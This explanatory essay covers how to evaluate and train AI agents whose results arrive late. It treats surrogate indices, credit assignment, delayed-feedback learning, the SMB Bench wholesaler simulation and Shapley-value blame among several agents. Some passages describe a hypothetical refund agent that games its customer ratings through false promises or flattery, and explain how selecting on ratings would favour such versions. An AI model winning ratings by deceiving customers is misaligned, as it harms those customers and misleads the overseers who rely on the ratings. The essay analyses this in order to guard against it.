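Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse, and suspected that published work exaggerates such reversals because they make better stories. Microsoft researchers could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

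The largest body of evidence comes from 200 randomised tests at Netflix, which compared 1,098 variants of its recommendation system with a control. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the conclusion from an index based on the first 14 days with the conclusion from the results after 63 days. The two conclusions matched about 95% of the time.

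That figure is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "no significant effect" would have been right for about 79% of the 63-day results. Using the index to make launch decisions is a harder test. Of the variants that would have been launched this way, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and they made up 65% of all the variants with a significant benefit. None of them turned out to be significantly harmful, which is probably the most reassuring result for a company worried about the paradox.

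The reversals that the workshop participants did know of came mostly from three areas, one of which is content quality. Facebook removed some of the quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, and the biggest change came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse in an experiment, people first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

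The second area is heavy monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing. At Airbnb, the best price for a night depends on how many days remain before the stay, so a short test can lead to the wrong conclusion.

These reversals appeared in randomised experiments that ran long enough to show them. An index learned from historical correlations can also indicate the wrong direction because of hidden common causes. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the number of advertisements. Compared with its results, estimates from several methods that used only non-experimental data were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

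A biased index may still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on their historical indices correlated strongly with long-term effects. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index gave almost the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months, while a policy aimed directly at short-term revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy. But the workshop participants warned that an index can give very narrow confidence intervals, which account for chance but not for the possibility of false assumptions.

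### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that companies may face a similar problem when they change a chatbot's language model or instructions. Small changes, such as a shorter greeting, give no obvious reason to expect more reversals than on a streaming service. The comparison is weaker when an agent can influence the early signal directly.

The Netflix index used early values of the quantity it was predicting. The 63-day outcome was a daily average that included the first 14 days, so 22% of its days had already happened. The workshop participants call such a measure an *autosurrogate*, and they found it hard to beat. The shop's autosurrogate would be callbacks in the first week, which the chain-ladder method already uses. A satisfaction rating is a different quantity from callbacks, so Netflix's results are little evidence that it can replace them.

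A support agent also talks to the person who gives the rating. The closest platform cases concern content quality, because clickbait gets clicks much as a false promise gets a five-star rating. Those cases are among the ones where reversals are most common. Participants called a related problem "metric gaming". For example, a company finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification on day 7. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it used to.

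Even if reversals are rare among all the versions a company tries, they can be common among the ones it chooses. Suppose the shop tests 100 versions. In 95 of them, satisfaction changes for honest reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The other five gain 10 points through false promises. The best of the honest versions will typically gain about 5 points, so the version with the highest ratings is almost certain to be one of the five. Training an agent on immediate ratings would strengthen this selection.

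The platforms' reassuring record therefore supports using early callbacks much more than using ratings, although an agent can still postpone those callbacks.

### Correcting for hidden common causes

Several recent methods try to make the surrogate index work when an unrecorded variable affects both the early signal and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two indirect measures of that variable, which in the refund example is the customer's temperament. The first measure could be how often the customer complained about deliveries last year. It must reflect temperament without affecting the rating or depending on the agent version, and the shop needs it in both datasets. The second could be how harshly the customer rated the courier. The shop needs it only in the historical data, and it must not help predict callbacks once temperament, the agent's rating and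 the other recorded characteristics are known.

The shop then looks for a formula that predicts callbacks from the agent's rating and past complaints, with errors that average zero at every level of the courier rating. A formula that didn't account for temperament would fail this check, because harsh raters would call back more often than predicted. The shop applies the formula that passes to the experiment in place of the ordinary index.

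In principle, this method would correct the error in the example with easy-going and demanding customers. It also requires past complaints to reflect temperament in the same way in both datasets, and callbacks to depend on ratings and temperament in the same way. Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a US training programme, and their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. But the method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so it would not correct the error in the false promise example.

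Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, address a different problem. They assume that the treatment works through a state nobody observes, such as the customer's real satisfaction, and that each early signal measures this state with error. The errors make the index underestimate the effect. In the simplest case, with *k* equally good signals and independent errors, it recovers the fraction

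kσ²_S / (kσ²_S + σ²_E),

where σ²_S is the variance of the hidden state and σ²_E the variance of each signal's error. If the error variance is four times that of the state, one signal recovers 20% of the effect and sixteen recover 80%. When there are many signals, Lal and colleagues recommend *ridge regression*, which shrinks the weights to keep them stable.

More signals make the estimate worse, however, if the agent can influence all of them. Suppose flattery raises every signal by the same amount but leaves the customer's real satisfaction unchanged. The true effect is zero, but the same fraction now determines how much of the fake improvement enters the estimate. That error would be four times as large with sixteen signals as with one.

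### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many randomised experiments can compare how much each one changed the early signal with how much it changed the late outcome. Because assignment was random, temperament can't explain a consistent pattern. If past changes that raised satisfaction by 10 points cut callbacks by only half a point, the shop should expect the next such change to cut them by half a point, even though the historical correlation suggests a full point. Economists call random assignment used in this way an *instrumental variable*.

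In small experiments, chance differences between groups bias the calculation. With 1,000 cases per version, chance alone gives the difference in satisfaction a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A group that happens to include more easy-going customers will have both better ratings and fewer callbacks, even if the change did nothing, so a simple regression across experiments will partly reproduce the misleading correlation. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment. They measure the change in the early signal in one part and the change in the outcome in another, so that the chance errors are unrelated.

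*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the approach to more flexible models. Some versions can also handle effects that bypass the main surrogate, if other early signals reveal them well enough. A key condition, in its simplest form, is that the surrogate's effect on the outcome does not depend on the hidden variable. The example with two temperaments violates this condition because better ratings reduce callbacks only among demanding customers.

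Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, predict an experiment's long-term effect from the effects in other experiments, rather than from data on individual customers. They used 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each new experiment, the method finds past ones whose daily effects followed a similar pattern from day 6 to day 19, and uses them to predict the effect on day 55. This was more accurate than predicting the outcome of each of the two groups and taking the difference. The data also gave strong evidence that effects and outcomes followed different trends over time, which suggests that surrogacy, comparability or both failed at DoorDash.

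This method doesn't need surrogacy, so it could in principle learn that a certain kind of change brings a short-lived gain. But the past experiments would have to include similar changes, and an agent's new way of winning good ratings may have no precedent. Few organisations have enough long experiments, either. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and that an index learned from one kind of change may give misleading results for another.

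Checking an existing surrogate takes less data than building one. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix used 123 past tests to compare the long-term gains it would have made if it had chosen which changes to launch using its old metric or a proposed replacement. The replacement did better, and Netflix adopted it. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores an existing metric's reliability and checks for groups of users in which it fails. For the shop, ratings might be a reliable surrogate for card refunds but not for bank transfers, which customers notice later.

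The workshop participants agreed that even a few long experiments are very valuable for this purpose. The shop could randomly assign cases to the two versions, then compare callbacks among satisfied customers once the callbacks have had time to arrive. To have an 80% chance of telling a callback rate of 4% from one of 8%, it would need about 550 satisfied customers per version. At 1,000 cases a week, it would have enough customers within two weeks but would still have to wait about a month for their callbacks.

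## Which of an agent's earlier actions caused the outcome?

Suppose a customer of the refund agent calls back on day eleven. Before closing the chat, the agent had looked up the order, read the returns policy, sent an instruction to the payment system and written several replies. The callback suggests that something went wrong, but doesn't show which action caused it. Working this out is the *credit assignment* problem, which arises even when a single agent took every action.

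The more work an agent does before a result arrives, the harder it is to tell which of its actions caused that result. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, used coding tasks that take from 10 to more than 200 turns, and the agent may get a single number at the end of a task. A turn is one response from the model, including its reasoning and any tool use.

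### Returns and discounts

In reinforcement learning, the *return* from a step is the total reward that follows it. Programs often count later rewards for less, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps 37% of its value, and one that arrives 500 steps later keeps 0.7%. If avoiding a callback is worth 100 points but the result comes 500 steps later, it counts for 0.66 points, less than an immediate five-star rating worth one point.

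The discount factor, γ, usually applies per step, not per day. With γ = 0.99, a result keeps 82% of its value if the agent takes 20 steps between sending a refund and learning the result, but only 13% if it takes 200 steps, even if the same number of days has passed. When every case has a definite end, developers can avoid this distortion by setting γ to 1, though they still have to work out which actions deserve the credit.

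### Waiting for the result or estimating it

The simplest approach, the *Monte Carlo* method, averages the full returns that followed each action. To test whether checking the payment ledger helps, the program compares callback rates after chats with and without the check. This requires no model of how the check works, but the result is noisy because everything else in the case also affects it. If the check lowers the callback rate from 6% to 5%, the shop needs about 8,100 cases with the check and 8,100 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 cases a week, collecting enough data on this one action takes about 16 weeks.

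*Bootstrapping* estimates the return before the final result is known. The program keeps an estimated value for each situation and adjusts it towards the estimate for the next situation. This reduces the noise, but the early estimates are wrong, and corrections reach earlier steps slowly. Suppose a case has 40 steps and each update closes a tenth of the gap to the next step's estimate. The first step's value doesn't change during the first 39 cases, and takes about 400 to get halfway to the right number. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that in the delayed-reward problems it analyses, the number of updates needed to correct the error grows exponentially with the delay.

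Bootstrapping can also fail permanently if the record leaves out something important. The kettle chat reads the same whether or not the refund went through. A program given only the chat assigns both cases the same value, so it can't learn that one payment action was better than another. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a small test like this, in which the first action decides the result but the steps in between look identical whichever action was taken. Bootstrapping within those steps failed. Using full returns worked, but less well as the researchers added irrelevant random rewards.

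Many algorithms mix the two approaches and give more credit to recent actions. This is often reasonable, but the agent's last action in a refund chat is usually to say goodbye, which probably has little effect on the outcome.

### Dividing the return among the steps

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the delayed reward back to the steps that made it more or less likely. It trains a neural network on completed cases to predict the final return at every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction. Ideally, the reward for step *t* is

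q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where q(s, a) is the expected return after action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the shop assigns −1 to a callback and 0 to its absence. The table shows one case in which the payment system returns an error.

| Event | Predicted chance of a callback | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | 6% | −0.06 |
| The payment instruction fails | 20% | −0.14 |
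| The agent closes the chat without retrying | 54% | −0.34 |
| The customer calls back | 100% | −0.46 |

The rewards add up to −1. If the customer never calls, the last reward becomes +0.54 and the total is 0, but the reward for closing the chat is still −0.34. The agent can therefore learn that closing the chat was a mistake even from failed refunds that nobody reports, provided that enough other customers reported theirs.

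Because the total reward stays the same in every case, Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) doesn't change, even when the predictions are poor. Poor predictions can still make the intermediate rewards misleading and slow down learning. The network also can't predict the penalty early unless the log shows a sign of the fault. If the log contained no payment error, the prediction would stay at 6% and almost the whole penalty would fall at the end.

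In one test, an agent could earn small immediate rewards by running from a bomb, or try to defuse it for a larger reward at the end. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb faster than the other methods at every delay. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm sped up learning in 32 games and raised the final score in 29, so the average benefit was modest. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later variants, including one that divides the return equally among the steps.

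### Reasoning back from the result

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how much more likely it makes each earlier action. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let h(a | x, y) be the probability that it took *a*, given that it later reached situation *y*. The expected return from the action is

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σ γᵏ · h(a | x, Xₖ)/π(a | x) · Rₖ],

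where r(x, a) is the immediate reward, Xₖ is the situation *k* steps later and Rₖ is the reward there. The average covers everything the agent does from *x*, including cases in which it took some other action.

Suppose the agent skips the ledger check in 20% of all refund cases and in 50% of those that end in a callback. The ratio h/π is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so a callback is 2.5 times as likely after a skipped check as on average. If the agent greets customers by name in 70% of all cases and in 70% of those that end in a callback, the ratio is 1, and the greeting gets no credit or blame.

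Another version looks back from the total return *Z* and gives an action the credit

(1 − π(a | x)/h(a | x, Z)) · Z.

If a callback counts as −1, a skipped check receives a credit of −0.6 whenever a callback follows. Callbacks follow 15% of skipped checks, so the average credit for skipping is −0.09. Its size matches the 9-percentage-point difference between the callback rate after skipping (15%) and the overall rate (6%).

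Hidden common causes can distort these ratios, just as they can distort a surrogate index. If the agent skips the check mainly when the payment system is overloaded, the shop has to include the overload in the description of the situation.

In small tests, the version based on later situations performed best when there was irrelevant noise, while the version based on the total return worked better when the program couldn't observe which situation it was in. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described the method as still largely theoretical and demonstrated only on very simple problems. One obstacle was learning the hindsight probabilities from limited data.

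### New methods for language-model agents

Language models offer another way to estimate those probabilities, because they can already predict to some extent what actions usually lead to. Most of the new methods are meant to improve on *GRPO*, a common training algorithm. In GRPO, the agent makes several attempts at a task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average and gives every action in the attempt the same credit. If six of eight attempts succeed, every action in a successful attempt gets +0.58, even if the agent opened the wrong page and had to go back.

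Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the model the successful result and measure the probability it then assigns to each action. They divide this probability by the average for all actions in the attempt and use the ratio to adjust the credit that GRPO assigns to the action. Because the average stands in for the action's original probability, an action the model would nearly always take can score highly even if it made no difference.

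*Retrospective in-context learning* asks for an explanation instead. A second language model reads what happened after an action and writes advice for that moment. The program adds the advice to the agent's instructions and measures how the probability of each action changes. The credit is proportional to

log(π′(a | s)/π(a | s)),

where π is the probability before the advice and π′ the probability after it. If the advice lowers the chance of skipping the ledger check from 20% to 5%, skipping gets −1.39 before scaling, and checking gets +0.17.

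*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a simple key-and-door puzzle, its method produced estimates from about 10 sample runs that were as accurate as Monte Carlo estimates from about 1,000. On four tasks in a small grid world, training took roughly a tenth as many steps as a standard algorithm with a language model of similar size. The method still worked when only 70% of the advice was right. However, the paper proves that any change the advice makes to the agent's action probabilities matches *some* reward function, which may not be the one the organisation cares about. The advice therefore needs testing against real results. A shop usually can't calculate the right answer for comparison, as the researchers could in the puzzle.

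*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to actions using the program that decides whether the agent succeeded. That program often makes several checks, such as whether a refund exists, whether its amount is right and whether it went to the right card. VICT separates these checks and traces each one to the actions that changed or revealed the relevant facts. If the refund went to the wrong card, VICT assigns the blame to the action that chose the card and not to the order lookup, which was correct. When the log doesn't support a link between a check and an action, VICT uses the ordinary GRPO credit instead.

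The tests used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. All figures are success rates for the same seven-billion-parameter language model.

| Rule for assigning credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every action (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| The model's hindsight, by Tan and colleagues | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |
| VICT's checks, with credit to the nearest action in time | 88.0% | 77.1% |
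| VICT's checks, with credit only to final commitments | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| VICT with its links shuffled at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |

The most informative control is in the last row, where shuffling the links removes nearly all of the gain. This is good evidence that the gain depends on which actions receive the credit. VICT also beat the best earlier method in a test with simulated retail customers, 56.6% to 51.3%. Writing the code to separate the checks took 6.5 to 11.5 hours per set of tasks. Li and colleagues caution that a link makes an action eligible for credit but doesn't prove that the action was necessary.

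These tasks are much easier to score than a deployed agent's work. ALFWorld attempts had at most 50 steps and WebShop attempts at most 15, and the result arrived as soon as the attempt ended. A callback comes with no checks to trace unless an employee investigates it and records what went wrong. The shop could then apply VICT's approach to the employee's findings, but only for faults that led to a callback.

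### Learning while results are outstanding

A program that learns while it works must keep acting before it knows the results of its earlier choices. Theorists measure its performance by *regret*, the reward from the best single option in hindsight minus the reward the program earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds to regret in *stochastic* problems, where each option has a fixed success rate, and multiplies it in *adversarial* ones, where the rates can change in any way.

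Suppose the shop is choosing between a version with a 6% callback rate and one with 8%. If it sends the roughly 1,400 cases it closes during the average lag to the worse version, it gets about 28 extra callbacks. The lag adds roughly that many only once, however long the shop continues, because the rates stay the same.

In the adversarial case, a simple remedy for a delay of *d* cases is to run *d* + 1 separate learners in rotation, so that each one has its last result before its next turn. If one learner's regret over *T* cases grows with √T, the learners' combined regret is

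(d + 1) · √(T/(d + 1)) = √(d + 1) · √T.

With a delay of 1,400 cases, the guarantee is about 37 times worse. Later algorithms reduce the penalty. Luan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zimmert and Seldin, in which regret grows with

√(KT) + √(D log K),

where *K* is the number of options and *D* is the sum of all the delays. The delay now has a term of its own, which increases only slowly with the number of options. All of these formulas bound the worst case, so a shop whose callback rates change gradually should do better.

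### When feedback arrives without labels

The bounds above assume that the program eventually receives data linking each result to the choice that produced it, but often it receives only a total. Suppose versions A and B each handle 500 cases, and the shop counts 70 callbacks without linking them to cases. That total fits callback rates of 6% for A and 8% for B, but it also fits 10% for A and 4% for B.

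Changing the share of cases each version handles can help the shop estimate their separate callback rates. If A handles 800 of the next 1,000 cases and the total is 64 callbacks, only rates of 6% for A and 8% for B fit both totals exactly. But the totals vary by chance, and the standard error of the estimated difference is about 3.7 percentage points. With labelled callbacks it would be 1.2 points, so the shop needs about nine times as many cases to get the same precision without labels. The unlabelled estimate also assumes that the shop knows which week's cases the callbacks came from. Because callbacks lag by ten days on average, the shop would have to use each version for long periods to keep their callbacks apart, and it could then mistake differences between the periods for differences between the versions.

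Luan and colleagues study a milder form of the problem, in which the program can match each total to its task but can't determine how much each turn contributed. Their program *steers* a coding agent by changing the model's internal activations, which can curb habits such as overthinking. At each turn, it picks one of several steering settings using a prediction of how well each would do. It receives only the combined result, after the task ends.

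If the program changed settings during a task, it can't tell how much each one contributed to the result. So it corrects its hints using only the tasks in which it kept one setting throughout, and gives these tasks extra weight to make up for the rest. It draws its random numbers once per task, which makes such tasks more common. The main part of the regret grows with √(KV), where *V* is the sum of the hints' squared errors, weighted by the length of each task. Halving the errors therefore halves this part. Luan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in the worst case.

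The formulas also show how much missing labels increase the penalty for delay. With K options, the penalty grows with √(log K) when late results arrive labeled, and with √K when the program gets one total per task and uninformative hints. For 100 options, these factors are about 2 and 10. A total gives little information about any one option unless the program uses only that option for whole tasks.

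On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the agent solved 55% of tasks without steering, 62% with the best fixed method and 65% with the new method. On the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 28.1%, 32.6% and 34.8%, respectively. The new method solved two more tasks there than the best fixed method, a difference that could easily be chance.

### A wholesaler with delayed consequences

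SMB Bench tests whether agents can work out the delayed effects of their own decisions and act on them. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put a language model in charge of buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, in which the model sees the business records and its own saved notes. It can make up to 60 tool calls a day to query the records, compare suppliers, place orders and update its notes. The only score is the business's profit at the end of the quarter, after as many as 5,400 calls.

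Several consequences are delayed or hidden. When a shelf is empty, the records don't show how much walk-in customers would have bought. When the wholesaler delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant may order less in later weeks. The model can guard against this by having the business buy the missing goods locally, but they cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price and use up cash needed for future stock.

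Each of the six businesses has three versions of the quarter. In the normal version, restaurants don't react to shortfalls. In the customer-loss version, the business loses two-thirds of their orders after three weeks if it repeatedly falls 10% short. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical to the model on the first morning, so an early clue can't explain later differences in its behaviour.

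Sixteen models played each of the 18 quarters three times, which gave 859 valid runs. Bansal and colleagues compared the models with a fixed buying rule that covers expected demand plus a small buffer. Only three models earned more than this rule on average. The table shows their mean profits and those of four others.

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Customer loss or supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|
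| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Some models bought competently in normal quarters but lost heavily in quarters when their decisions had delayed costs. DeepSeek's profit was about $16,000 lower in those quarters than in normal ones, compared with a drop of $5,500 for the fixed rule. A scripted expert that protected every account from the first day earned $10,795, so even the best models could have earned more.

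### Knowing the cause and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely. Restaurants reacted to shortfalls in 323 quarters, and in 69 of these (21.4%) the models wrote that falling orders were linked to their own short deliveries. In only 12 (3.7%) did they also extend protection to all six accounts within three days of making the link. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 runs and acted promptly in none. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on protection until day 71.

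These percentages understate how well some models handled the problem. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all its accounts and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of the products its accounts ordered, so their customers had little reason to order less and the models had little drop in orders to explain. The analysis also relies on notes and summaries of the models' reasoning, which can leave out the real reason for a decision.

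Models failed to act on their own diagnoses in other cases too. In 107 of 136 cases in which a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. After broccoli sold out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

The normal quarters, in which customers did not react to shortfalls, served as a control. None of the nine models increased its protection of accounts clearly more in the customer-loss quarters than in the normal ones. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, increased protection by 13 percentage points between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters but by 26 points in normal quarters, so the 13-point increase is not good evidence that it learned from lost orders.

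In one run, Gemini 4 Argon solved the credit-assignment problem by comparing accounts it had treated differently. It protected two accounts on day 2. On day 10, it detected that these accounts had kept their orders while the four unprotected ones had cut theirs by about half, and it protected the rest that morning.

### Learning by replay

SMB Bench can restore any morning of a recorded run exactly, with the same stock, cash, notes and future random events. Bansal and colleagues used this to replay 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more after a shortage but had not done so. Adding the extra orders raised the quarter's net value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

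They also used replay to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The program restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 from another model's run, then let Qwen finish the quarter four times. A continuation scored 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Its credit was

(R − R̄)/R̄,

where *R* is its score and R̄ is the average score of the four. If one continuation succeeded, it got +3 and the others got −1. If all four succeeded or all four failed, the program learned nothing from them. All four shared the same past and the same future random events, so an earlier mistake or a lucky week of demand couldn't explain why one did better. The credit still covered every action after the restored morning, so the method narrowed the search for the cause to between 5 and 30 days.

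Other ways of training did worse. Rewarding good orders of a single product raised the daily scores but reduced profit over 90 days, because products share delivery fees, storage and cash. An earlier Qwen model trained to copy the actions of successful runs broke down in 17 of 24 test continuations and never beat the original run.

When the reward was profit in dollars, a continuation could get positive credit even if it lost much more than the original run. A crash counted as a loss of about $65,000. If one of four continuations crashed and the other three each lost $20,000, each of those three did $15,000 better than the average of the other continuations and got positive credit. With this reward, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates, compared with 94% when the program scored only success or failure.

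Bansal and colleagues then tested the trained model for 12 quarters on a business that was not in its training data. It lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, while the untrained model lost $5,984 with the same instructions. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so training could plausibly have made results anywhere from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better per quarter. On the business used for development, the untrained model did slightly better once the comparison left out a failed run.

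The evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger. After training, the model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. It recognised that empty shelves hide demand at almost the same rate as before (85.6%, compared with 84.7%). Training seems to have made the model more consistent without improving its diagnosis. This consistency was expensive because the model held too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190.

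The trained model finished ahead of 8 of the 16 benchmark models on this business, but the comparison favours it because its instructions included rules the researchers had worked out from other businesses' records, such as protecting every account from the first day. The 16 models had to discover such rules themselves.

### What can exact replay show?

In a simulator with exact replay, a researcher can measure the effect of one order in a particular run by changing it, keeping everything else the same and seeing how the quarter would have ended. This isn't possible in a live deployment. The refund shop could restore an old chat and have the agent check the ledger this time, but it couldn't rerun the customer's next eleven days to see what would have changed.

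A randomised comparison would estimate the average effect of the check, but not whether a check would have prevented a particular customer's callback. It would also take the 16 weeks calculated earlier if the effect is one percentage point. A simulator can run those cases much faster, record demand that doesn't appear in real sales figures, and let people see an action's consequences before they rate it.

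However, replay shows what caused an outcome only within the simulator. In SMB Bench, restaurants cut their orders after shortfalls because the designers wrote that rule, and the designers kept only delayed effects large enough to matter in most of the businesses. Real customers may forgive a short delivery or leave after the first one. A company that builds a simulator of its own work should therefore use it to find promising changes, then test a few in randomised live trials. If the simulator predicts that a ledger check will halve callbacks but the trial shows almost no effect, the company shouldn't trust the simulator to identify which of the agent's actions cause callbacks.

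## How is responsibility divided when several actors handled the case?

Many cases involve several actors. Suppose the shop has a drafting agent prepare each refund, a checking agent compare the draft with the payment ledger, and a human approver release the money. A customer asks about a $90 refund that the shop has already paid. The drafting agent misses the earlier payment and drafts a second refund, the checking agent doesn't flag it, and the approver releases it without opening the file. Three weeks later, a bookkeeper finds that the shop has lost $90.

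The file shows the checking agent's flags but not the ledger, so neither flagging the draft nor opening the file would have prevented the loss on its own. The shop would have avoided the loss if the drafting agent had been right, or if the checking agent had flagged the draft and the approver had opened the file.

### Cause, duty and remedy

A manager who asks who was responsible may want to know who could have prevented the loss by acting differently. Correcting the drafting agent alone would have prevented it, but correcting only the checking agent or only the approver would not have. However, someone can be a cause of the loss without having done anything wrong. For example, there would have been no second refund without the customer's message.

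The manager may instead want to know who failed to do their job, which depends on what the shop asked of each actor. If the shop requires every file to be opened, the approver broke that rule. But if it also expects 400 approvals an hour, or one every nine seconds, much of the fault lies with whoever set the target.

The manager may instead want to know whom to correct to prevent the next loss. That depends on what each remedy costs and how much loss it would prevent. Here the best remedy may involve none of the three actors, because the payment system could block a second refund on the same order.

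### Where the simple test fails

The usual test for causation is whether the harm would still have happened if one actor had acted differently and the others had acted the same. This test gives strange answers when faults combine.

Suppose the drafting agent enters a card number that no longer exists, and the payment system also loses the instruction. Either fault alone would stop the refund, so correcting only one still leaves the customer without the money. By this test, neither fault caused the failure. Philosophers call this situation *overdetermination*.

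Now suppose the shop has no approver, and a duplicate refund goes out because the drafting agent drafted it and the checking agent missed it. Correcting either fault would have prevented the $90 loss, so the test assigns $90 to each agent, or $180 in total.

Randomness can also make the wrong step look responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests a step in a recorded run by having the agent decide that step again and continue from there. The agent then repeats every later step too, and those may turn out differently by chance, so an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can appear to have caused it. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the result.

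### Dividing a $90 loss

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that distributes blame among all the actors together using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. This means correcting the actors one at a time, in every possible order, and noting whose correction avoids the loss.

| Order of correction | Whose correction avoids the loss |
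|---|---|
| Drafting agent, checking agent, approver | Drafting agent |
| Drafting agent, approver, checking agent | Drafting agent |
| Checking agent, drafting agent, approver | Drafting agent |
| Approver, drafting agent, checking agent | Drafting agent |
| Checking agent, approver, drafting agent | Approver |
| Approver, checking agent, drafting agent | Checking agent |

The drafting agent's correction is the one that avoids the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is four-sixths of $90, or $60. The checking agent and the approver get $15 each. Blaming whoever handled the case last would put all $90 on the approver, whose correction alone would have saved nothing. SZZ can make a similar mistake when it traces a code fault to the last person who edited the line.

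In general, let *v(S)* be the loss avoided if everyone in group *S* had acted correctly and everyone else had acted as they did. With *n* actors, the share of actor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out actor *i*, and |S| is the size of the group.

The shares always add up to the avoidable loss. In each of the two simpler examples above, $90 is at stake and the method assigns $45 to each fault, but the fixes needed are different. If either fault alone is enough to cause the loss, the shop has to fix both, but if the loss requires both faults, it can fix whichever is cheaper.

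Shah tested a version that samples orders at random, using a simulated run in which two steps had gone wrong and a third was irrelevant. The estimated shares of responsibility were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the correct 0.455, 0.455 and 0. Estimates for real failures can't be checked this way because the correct shares aren't known.

The method requires knowing what would have happened under every combination of correct and incorrect actions, which means 8 combinations for three actors and 1,024 for ten. Somebody also has to decide what the correct action was and who counts as a separate actor. If the shop required two approvers and both had to open the file, the drafting agent's share would rise to $67.50 and the other three would get $7.50 each, halving the checking agent's share even though its work was the same.

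These shares do not measure moral blame, because the calculation leaves out what each actor knew, what the shop had asked of them, and how hard it would have been to act differently. For example, an approver who had nine seconds per file gets the same $15 share as one who had all afternoon.

### Charging for a shared loss

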